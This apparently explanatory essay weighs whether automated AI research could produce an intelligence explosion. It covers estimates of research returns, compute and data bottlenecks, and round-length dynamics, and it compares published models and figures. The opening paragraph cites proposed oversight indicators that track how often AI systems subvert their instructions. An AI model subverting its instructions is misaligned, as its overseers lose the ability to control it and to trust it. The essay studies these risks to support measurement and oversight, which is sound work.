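In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose indicators that would fill some of these gaps. They want companies to track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, how the company divides its computing power among uses, and what share of the research budget goes on capital, such as chips, rather than labour. They regard headcount, compute and the capital share as relatively easy to collect. Controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative than surveys but take much more effort. They also propose indicators of human oversight, including how often AI makes high-stakes research decisions and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

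Cunningham and colleagues show that the response of research effort to better AI equals γ (gamma) times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Gamma compares the value of a more capable AI researcher with the value of more copies. An older study implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 per index point. Reaching the 15% threshold would therefore require about half of all research spending to go to running AI researchers if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the actual share, so learning each company's figure would considerably narrow the uncertainty.

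Companies have a reason to keep such numbers private. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could show other developers how to go faster. He has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive indicators confidentially to governments, which might then publish industry totals. That would keep each company's methods secret, but there are so few leading developers that the totals could still reveal a good deal about each of them.

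## Can automated research outrun diminishing returns?

After full automation, AI progress accelerates only if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. Most central estimates of r for AI software are above 1, but they are uncertain enough that the true value could easily be below 1. All of them come from periods when humans did the research, so applying them to an automated workforce assumes that it would face the same diminishing returns.

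### Comparing two growth rates

Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times A doubles in a year by the number of times research effort doubles. Suppose the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, so that A doubles about 1.6 times a year. If research effort doubles once a year, r is 1.6. If research effort grows fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings, r is only 0.7. So rapid progress is not evidence of a high r if research effort grew even faster.

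The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, maintaining the same rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken substantially more research labour as researchers used up the easier ideas. The economy as a whole shows a similar pattern. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, a 36-fold increase overall, yet economic growth did not speed up to match.

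This evidence shows that β is above zero, but r can still be well above 1. In computer hardware, for example, research effort had to keep rising, but Forethought reports Tom Davidson's estimate that r has historically been about 7, and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. Both figures may be somewhat too high. They are also based on research spending, which covers equipment as well as researchers, so r for labour alone would be lower.

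### Estimates from older fields

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of r for AI software in a Forethought report. Most come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

Efficiency gains in computer vision are hard to measure even in hindsight. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. With the same growth in researchers, OpenAI's slower rate would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.8.

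Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software are 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill note that chess has much better data on output than other fields, because the ratings of chess programs show progress over time instead of a single average rate. Chess is also the only one of these fields with a central estimate below 1. Chess programs have little in common with today's leading AI systems, but the result is a reason not to assume that software research generally has high returns.

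Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these data leave out. They think improvements after a model's main training run, together with methods that let it run faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is then roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would no longer grow, a problem the next section covers. Each of these adjustments is about as large as the gap between computer chess and reinforcement learning, so the final range depends at least as much on judgement as on data.

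Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 1.2 in their simulation, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 that also allows for progress fizzling out.

### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, using OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. This gives more weight to productive researchers than a headcount would. Chan and colleagues, however, describe the measure as a count of authors.

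For output, they used existing estimates of how quickly software in each field had improved. Each field had only one average growth rate, so they had to assume that its software had improved at a constant rate.

They then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible parameter values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. One average rate per field can't narrow that range much, so the results remain uncertain.

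| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.727–2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.380–2.708 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.069–3.212 |

Chan and colleagues list the three intervals without naming the fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the figures for computer vision and language models, so by elimination the widest interval is for reinforcement learning.

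Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are also the most relevant of the three, because automated researchers will probably be built on them. Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence that automated research could outrun diminishing returns. But the interval covers only the uncertainty within the model used to estimate it, not the possibility that the number of papers is a poor measure of research effort.

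Ho and Whitfill describe another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Their figures imply that staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute 3.7-fold. They give compute two-thirds of the weight because they estimate that it accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. With this weighting, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew threefold, which puts r at about 0.96.

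The estimate of r for language models is 1.89 when research input is measured by papers and 0.96 when it is measured by company inputs. The lower estimate is outside the 90% interval of the higher one, which suggests that the choice of measure creates more uncertainty than the interval shows.

Cunningham and colleagues recommend the same kind of weighted average, with separate weights for researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Their value of 1 for r is close to 0.96, but this is not independent confirmation because the two works share an author, Whitfill, and use similar data.

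### How much the value of r matters

The next table varies r in Chan and colleagues' 17-month example. It keeps λ at 1.40 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, so a higher r means a lower β. The times are calculations from the growth equation, not forecasts by any of these authors.

| r | Where the value comes from | Each doubling takes | Time to ten times the starting pace | Growth of A by then |
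|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | Computer vision, low end | 44% longer than the last | never | – |
| 1.07 | Language models, low end | 94% as long as the last | 5.6 years | about 100 billion-fold |
| 1.26 | Computer vision, central | 82% as long | 22 months | about 2,900-fold |
| 1.39 | Chan and colleagues' average | 76% as long | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 1.89 | Language models, central | 63% as long | 11 months | about 33-fold |
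| 3.2 | Language models, high end | 51% as long | 8 months | about 11-fold |

If r is 0.73, software keeps improving, but the first three doublings take 20 months, and by then the pace has fallen to a third of its initial rate. At the low end of the range for reinforcement learning, where r is 0.38, the second doubling alone takes 22 months.

An error in r matters much more if the true value is lower than estimated. The tenfold pace arrives nine months sooner if r is 3.2 instead of 1.39, but about four years later if r is 1.07. Even if improvements never became harder to find (β = 0), reaching that pace would take six and a half months. For predicting the timing, knowing whether r is clearly above 1 therefore matters more than knowing exactly how high it is.

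An r just above 1 might not produce an explosion. At 1.07, software would have to improve by about eleven orders of magnitude before its pace of improvement rose tenfold. Davidson and Houlden assume that between six and sixteen orders of magnitude are available, so software could reach its limits first. The table also uses a generous λ of 1.40. With a λ of 1 and the same r of 1.07, reaching the tenfold pace would take nearly eight years.

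### Errors in measuring research effort

Counting papers in one field misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Language models, for example, use a technique from computer vision research called "residual connections", which pass information around layers of a network. But adding all computer vision papers to the count would make it too high, because most of them have nothing to do with language models.

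The effect on r depends on how fast the missing effort grew. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. A measure that covers only companies would then overstate the growth of research effort and make the estimate of r too low. If software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and company research effort 2.4-fold, r is just under 1.1. But if half of the relevant effort came from universities, where it grew by only 35% a year, r would be about 1.6.

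That correction would be too large if university research contributes little at the scale of the leading models. Ho and Whitfill accept that ideas from outside the companies may often fail at that scale. The average quality of researchers may also have changed as the field grew. If many newcomers were less productive, useful effort grew more slowly than the paper count, and r is higher than the estimate.

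Existing estimates of λ may also be too high for an intelligence explosion because they come from a much smaller workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing AI workforce would begin with the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel. The remaining tasks would benefit less from additional researchers, so λ would fall as the workforce grew.

### Errors in measuring progress

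Existing estimates of r for AI software are mostly based on training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its models run. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether research effort has the same returns for both kinds of efficiency.

The available data suggest that running efficiency has improved faster than training efficiency. Eth and Davidson report that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, while the cost of running a model with a given level of performance halved about every 3.6 months after late 2021. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of the fall in cost, but Eth and Davidson attribute most of it to software. If running efficiency improves faster for the same research effort, estimates based on training efficiency are too low for counting AI researchers.

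Most estimates of r also leave out gains from work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools for AI agents. This makes them too low, but it's unclear by how much. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual techniques often gave more than a fivefold efficiency gain in particular domains, but these gains may not carry over to AI research.

Estimates for software as a whole give a better idea of how large this error could be. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one estimate is that efficiency in the main training run grows threefold a year. Other estimates, for all software improvements together, are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. If research effort grows at the same rate in each case, using 3.5-fold instead of threefold raises r by only 14%, while using tenfold more than doubles it. Eth and Davidson's adjustment of up to a factor of two is therefore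 possible, but near the top of what these estimates support.

The assumption of constant progress may also be wrong. Ho and Whitfill mention that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, may have sped up software progress. An average over earlier years would then understate the current rate. But r would be higher only if research effort had sped up less than software progress did.

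Growing computing power creates an error in the opposite direction, because some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments. No calculation combines all these errors in a way that shows their net direction.

### Capability is more than extra headcount

Many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, yet the growth equation treats a more capable system as a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli's alternative model separates progress in efficiency (how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform) from progress in capability (the share of research tasks it can perform at all). Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, so the model still treats quantity as a substitute for quality within a task.

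An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace. The company gains no extra AI labour if only capability improves, because it has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year and that research staff grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the two growth rates gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

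The main evidence is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. On its own, it implies 3.2-fold annual growth and returns of about 1.36. But it comes from a small set of models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training, which lowers the estimate of returns to 1.07.

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and assumes that a system can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. Based on the lengths of 96 METR tasks, each doubling of this limit automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in the limit to software and estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate is less secure than its high value suggests,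 because METR chose tasks that it could time and score, and much real research is harder to test.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from a range for each input. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

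These results cast doubt on Eth and Davidson's decision to raise r to account for new capabilities. In Tadepalli's model, being able to do new tasks cannot make up for slow efficiency growth. Part of the adjustment may still be justified, because Eth and Davidson also count better performance on existing tasks as a capability gain, whereas Tadepalli counts it as efficiency.

After full automation, no task would require a human, so the capability condition would no longer matter. The result would then depend on the efficiency returns, which were above 1 in 56% of the runs. This is much weaker support for an explosion than Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 for language models, and the difference comes mostly from how progress and research effort are measured.

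### What experiments could settle

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of historical data has limited value and that experiments would now teach us more. For example, experiments could help show how much software progress comes from better training data. Past studies compared published models that differed in both algorithms and training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Researchers could instead train an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data, then compare the gains.

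If better data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, since more AI researchers might not produce good data at the same rate. But they acknowledge that AI could also improve data, for example by filtering it or by creating new problems for models to practise on.

Another proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how many software improvements each group finds. Random assignment matters because well-funded teams may also have better researchers, so comparing existing teams could mislead. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, a growing AI workforce could make progress on a fixed stock of chips. If the small-budget groups found far fewer improvements, the historical values of r would be too optimistic for an explosion without new hardware.

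Another set of experiments would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could try many ideas in small runs and save large runs for the best. If small runs are often misleading, researchers would need a large run to test each new idea. Running these experiments at the scale of the leading models takes as much computing power as training one of them, so very few organisations could do it.

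These experiments would mainly show what limits research. Better estimates of r also require better records of progress and effort. In Tadepalli's calculation, knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. AI companies already have much of the necessary information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, along with the breakdown of research spending discussed earlier.

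## Would limited computing power or data stop the acceleration?

The growth equation leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. A new training method can look promising in theory and still make a model worse, and developers usually find out by training a model with it. If a company gained millions of automated researchers but no extra chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas. Tadepalli, who estimated the two returns, leaves the computing power used for experiments to future work.

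Experiments already take most of the computing power used to develop AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments, including training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Companies evidently find experiments valuable, but we can't tell from these shares how much progress would slow if each researcher could run fewer of them.

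### Replacing chips with researchers

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, a shortage of chips limits what any number of researchers can achieve. Economists often use a formula in which σ stays constant whatever the mix of inputs:

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

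Y is research effort, K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, all scaled to equal 1 today. The weight α is then compute's share of research spending, if the company spends efficiently. The parameter ρ (rho) determines the elasticity through σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means that σ is below 1.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, uses this formula for the pace of software progress. Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal shares (α = 0.5), a ρ of −0.5 gives

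0.5^(1/−0.5) = 0.5^(−2) = 4

Progress could then never be more than four times as fast as today, no matter how many researchers the company had or how clever they were. The table gives the cap for other values, along with the pace for two finite increases in labour.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
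| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 316 | none |

Raising ρ from −0.5 to −0.1 raises the cap about 250-fold, from 4 to about 1,000, but the two values are very hard to tell apart in practice. If a company doubled its researchers and kept its chips the same, research effort would rise by 37% if ρ were −0.5 and by 41% if it were −0.1. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would be cheap and useful, but managers' guesses would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points to distinguish between the two values.

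The cap on the pace also depends on compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate this share at about two-thirds, which would lower the cap from 32 to about 8 if ρ is −0.2, and from 1,024 to about 58 if ρ is −0.1. Assuming equal shares therefore favours a fast explosion.

### From a cap on speed to a limit on size

Progress would not stay at the cap once it got there. Improvements keep getting harder to find, and if extra researchers no longer add much effort, nothing offsets this and the pace falls. In the growth equation, with today's pace set to 1, the pace is back where it started when

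E^λ / A^β = 1, or A = E^(λ/β) = E^r

If r is 1.39, Chan and colleagues' average, and research effort can rise at most 5.7-fold, software improves by a factor of about 11 before progress slows to today's pace. If effort can rise 32-fold, the factor is about 120, and if it can rise 1,024-fold, the factor is about 15,000. After that, software would keep improving, but more slowly than it does now. These factors are upper limits because they assume the company has unlimited labour from the start.

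Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when the acceleration could continue without end. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is below 1, new improvements must become easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

If σ is exactly 1, an explosion requires r multiplied by labour's share to exceed 1. If labour and compute have equal shares, r has to be above 2. Eth and Davidson halve their range for r, which corresponds to this case. The same correction lowers Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. So even if compute imposes no cap, the need for experiments could prevent an explosion.

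But Whitfill and Wu define an explosion as growth that keeps accelerating forever. A burst that speeds up progress 20-fold and ends after two orders of magnitude would not meet this definition, but it would still fit years of progress into months.

### The case for an early stop

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that compute would probably stop an explosion early. Among the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each three- to fourfold a year. They take their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, from American manufacturing, where one study puts it at 0.7 between labour and capital. They write that this value would make a software explosion fizzle out within one order of magnitude.

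Their essay does not include the calculation, but the growth equation gives a similar result. An elasticity of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.4 and a cap of five to six. The pace returns to today's after software improves five- to sixfold if r is 1, or about tenfold if r is 1.39.

The argument's weak point is that its number comes from manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, and they admit that the quality of their evidence is low. The matching growth rates add little support, because research staff at the leading companies have also grown two- to threefold a year, so it is hard to tell which input mattered.

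They also argue that decades of better programming tools have automated much of research without dramatically accelerating it. METR's finding that the pace doubled at Anthropic weakens this argument, but it is equally compatible with a cap of five or 1,000.

### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. Their data consists of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during this period. The more that companies increased compute per researcher in response, the higher the elasticity.

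The paper estimates σ in two ways. One uses the raw amount of compute and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2.6% more compute per researcher. At that value, compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other, so limited compute would not cap the acceleration.

The other counts how many near-frontier experiments the compute could run, where each experiment's size is a fixed fraction of the company's largest training runs. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

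A made-up example shows how the same behaviour can produce both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, pay stays the same and a company quadruples its compute per researcher. Quantity has risen fourfold after a twofold change in price, so σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also become four times as big. An experiment at 1% of that size needs four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much as before. Each researcher still runs the same number of experiments despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

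The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If experiments of a fixed size can teach researchers what they need, cheaper compute lets them run far more experiments than they used to, but otherwise they have gained little.

The data cannot settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a company divides its compute between research and training, OpenAI's 1 to 3 ratio in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has never changed, which is a serious problem when estimating how companies respond to the cost of such experiments. It also makes research compute in their data simply training compute divided by three. Their near-frontier calculation uses training compute to help explain research compute, so the close fit is partly automatic.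 The ratio also looks very different from the 90% share for experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite, perhaps because training is defined differently in the two sources.

The raw-compute estimate has problems too. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated another way. That is below 1, which would mean a cap of around 300 at equal shares, but the difference from 1 isn't statistically clear. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which of their two approaches is correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

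### Can better research make up for fewer experiments?

Forethought's note argues that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, so compute would not limit an explosion until its late stages. Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible because abundant labour could do so much with the same chips. Automated researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the code. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea at a thousandth of the scale, so estimates from manufacturing may well be too low.

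The existing estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, but we can't tell from eight guesses whether the cap is 10 or 1,000.

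He also objects that economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody knows whether the formula holds that far out. If it doesn't, his own range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0, is no better supported than a cap of 5.

Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise production to suit the inputs they have. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. But they would probably need to run experiments to find out which new ways of doing AI research succeed.

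The most powerful reply is that better software makes experiments cheaper. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. In the formula, both K and L are then multiplied by A, and so is research effort:

[α·(AK)^ρ + (1 − α)·(AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A · [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Neither input falls behind the other, so ρ no longer matters. The condition for acceleration is once again that r exceeds 1.

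This works if experiments at a fixed level of capability are enough, but not if useful experiments have to be near the frontier. Better software makes the largest training run more productive by the same factor as the experiments, so the number of experiments that can be run at 1% of its size stays the same. A company could avoid the problem for a while by making its models more efficient to train and run instead of more capable. Its workforce would then grow rapidly without becoming smarter.

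Forethought doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential to software progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is the best historical evidence in the debate, but it describes the world as a whole. The relevant number for a company's research is how many such experiments that company ran, and there is no public record of this.

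### The world with one slow researcher

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues against the formula with a thought experiment. A company has today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical employee of an AI company but thinks ten times as slowly. Someone there could use the same formula to conclude that even billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times faster than Bob. That is absurd, because today's AI companies make progress far more than four times faster than he would.

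The thought experiment shows that a cap applies only from a particular starting point, but it does not refute the formula. If today's workforce has 1,000 people, Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of its labour. With a ρ of −0.5 and equal shares today, the formula gives Bob's company about 0.0004 times today's pace, and unlimited labour would make it about 10,000 times as fast. The cap of four applies only if researchers and chips both limit progress today. Davidson thinks they do, because companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute.

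Greenblatt also offers a less extreme case, in which a company's employees think at a tenth of the speed of OpenAI's and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median. He argues that if that company would make progress ten times more slowly, one with faster and better employees should make progress ten times faster. But the formula isn't symmetrical in this way. With a ρ of −0.4, a tenth of the labour cuts the pace to about a quarter, while ten times the labour raises it only 2.4-fold. The two sides disagree about whether real research is more symmetrical.

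His historical argument is stronger. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by only three or four. If ρ were well below zero, labour would now be such a severe bottleneck that more chips would be nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them. Davidson accepts this as evidence against a low ρ if the input is raw compute. But it is much weaker evidence if the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less.

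### Several routes, or several bottlenecks?

Forethought adds that progress needs only one route that goes far enough without large experiments, even if the others are stuck. That route might be better tools around existing models, for instance, or better training data.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a route could stop producing gains. Suppose a system relies on two processes, each using half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computation, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. They call the result a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a natural ceiling. If the code that runs on the chips achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, optimising it can at most double its efficiency.

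A METR experiment suggests that cheap AI labour doesn't automatically keep finding improvements, because today's agents exhaust the easy ones quickly. Agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' progress cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and better agents may keep improving for longer.

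Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. This is his personal judgement, and he calls the numbers very tentative.

### Improvements that only work at scale

Past improvements also provide evidence about whether small experiments can replace large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold increase in the efficiency of training language models between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying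 their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Adding rough estimates from other studies still left the total below 100.

Most of the missing gains seem to come from improvements whose value grows with the size of the training run. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to the Transformer, the design behind today's models. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the computation of an LSTM to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the switch reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 350 at 2023 compute budgets. The switch and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gains they can explain, measured in orders of magnitude.

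The result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the paper projects from such models to training runs many thousands of times larger. The gains it accounts for total 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. It also omits reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the progress since 2023.

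If the finding holds, a method that would be excellent at full scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small experiment, and researchers would discard it. This is the best evidence against Davidson's hope that automated researchers could extrapolate from ever smaller runs. However, the Transformer's advantage was already visible in Gundlach and colleagues' small models, and it grew in a regular way. Researchers who compare several small sizes may therefore be able to see which methods improve with scale.

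The finding also makes it more likely that estimates of r count gains from more computing power as the result of research. Suppose a company trains the same type of model every year on more and more compute. Without any new invention, the model's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. This apparent progress would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

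But a company with fixed hardware would still have its present scale. If its researchers found another design as good as the Transformer, the company could gain the full benefit at that scale. If other experiments do use 90% of its computing power, it could also give them all up to make its largest training run up to ten times bigger, though only once.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a more pessimistic possibility, in which each algorithm is useful only up to a level set by the available compute. Better algorithms would then go unused until more chips arrived. More optimistically, they suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If developers expected a fixed amount, they would look for methods that make better use of it, as university researchers with small budgets already do. No one has tested how much such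 a change of direction could achieve.

### Would the data run out?

Language models first learn from huge amounts of text, most of it written by people. The supply of good text grows slowly, and a software explosion would not make people write faster. But if the number of chips stayed fixed, the need for text would also grow more slowly than software improves. The usual rule for training is to increase model size and data in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in effective compute requires ten times as much text, and a thousandfold increase requires about 32 times as much.

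Even this may be too high, because some improvements let a model learn more from each page. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis that finds most past software progress came from such improvements and implies that data will not become a bottleneck. But they also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, through better filtering and new data made for later stages of training. They think filtering gives a one-time boost, but data for later training could be easier to expand, and AI could help produce it.

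Synthetic data, which AI models write themselves, is the obvious substitute for human text. It is most useful where a computer can check the answer. For example, a model can attempt a million programming problems, run the tests and learn from the attempts that pass. This partly turns a shortage of data into a shortage of computing power, because every attempt uses chips that could have run AI researchers or experiments.

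Many important skills have no such check. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil calls generating enough good data on making and carrying out plans a significant unsolved problem. Nobody can quickly score a business strategy that takes two years to succeed or fail. Some sceptics conclude that an isolated AI company could not reach superintelligence in most fields. In their view, its systems would keep improving on the company's own tests, but the improvement would not carry over to customers, laboratories or markets, where the relevant data come only from use.

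This argument is much stronger against broad superintelligence than against the feedback loop. The loop needs systems that are good at AI research, and a company can check many research results on its own chips by training a model and measuring it. Copies of an AI system could also pool what they learn, so each could benefit from thousands of experiments, while a human researcher might see only a few dozen. The result could be the "narrow" acceleration described earlier, with software and mathematics ahead of messier fields.

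The loop itself could still work poorly if the company's tests don't measure research ability well. Automated researchers might then raise benchmark scores quickly but fail to find major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. But Cunningham and colleagues note that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn this efficiently. It could then acquire the missing skills from far less real-world data than today's models need.

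## Which tasks and waiting times could hold the pace down?

Even a company with plenty of chips and data has to finish one improvement before using it to make the next. Toby Ord focuses on this wait in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions. In the standard growth equation, every improvement adds to the workforce immediately. Ord shows that growth to infinity is much harder to achieve in a model that includes the delay.

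### Why the length of each round matters

Suppose every round takes three months but the gains get bigger. The first round doubles the software level A, the next multiplies it by 4, and the two after that by 16 and 256. After a year, software is about 33,000 times better. The doubling time has halved with every round, from three months to about 11 days.

In the growth equation, if the first doubling of A takes 3 months, the next 1.5, the next 0.75 and so on, A reaches infinity after six months. If each round takes a fixed three months, A has risen only eightfold by then. It never becomes infinite, because any period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

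To reach infinity in a finite time, a process has to complete infinitely many rounds whose lengths add up to a finite total. Rounds that keep getting shorter can still add up to an infinite total. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the round number), a hundred rounds take about five years and a million take about 14, but the total keeps growing without limit. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total never exceeds 24 months. When rounds shrink this fast, the size of the gains hardly matters, because even adding the same fixed amount to A each round would take it to infinity.

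In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that meets this condition. Chips had been doubling in speed about every two years. If AI systems did the research behind this progress, each doubling would make them think twice as fast and halve the time to the next one. The doublings would take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and the speed would reach infinity after four years. The same arithmetic applies to software.

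The next table adds a minimum of one month per round to his example.

| Doublings | Total improvement | Months without a minimum | Months with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64-fold | 47.3 | 47.5 |
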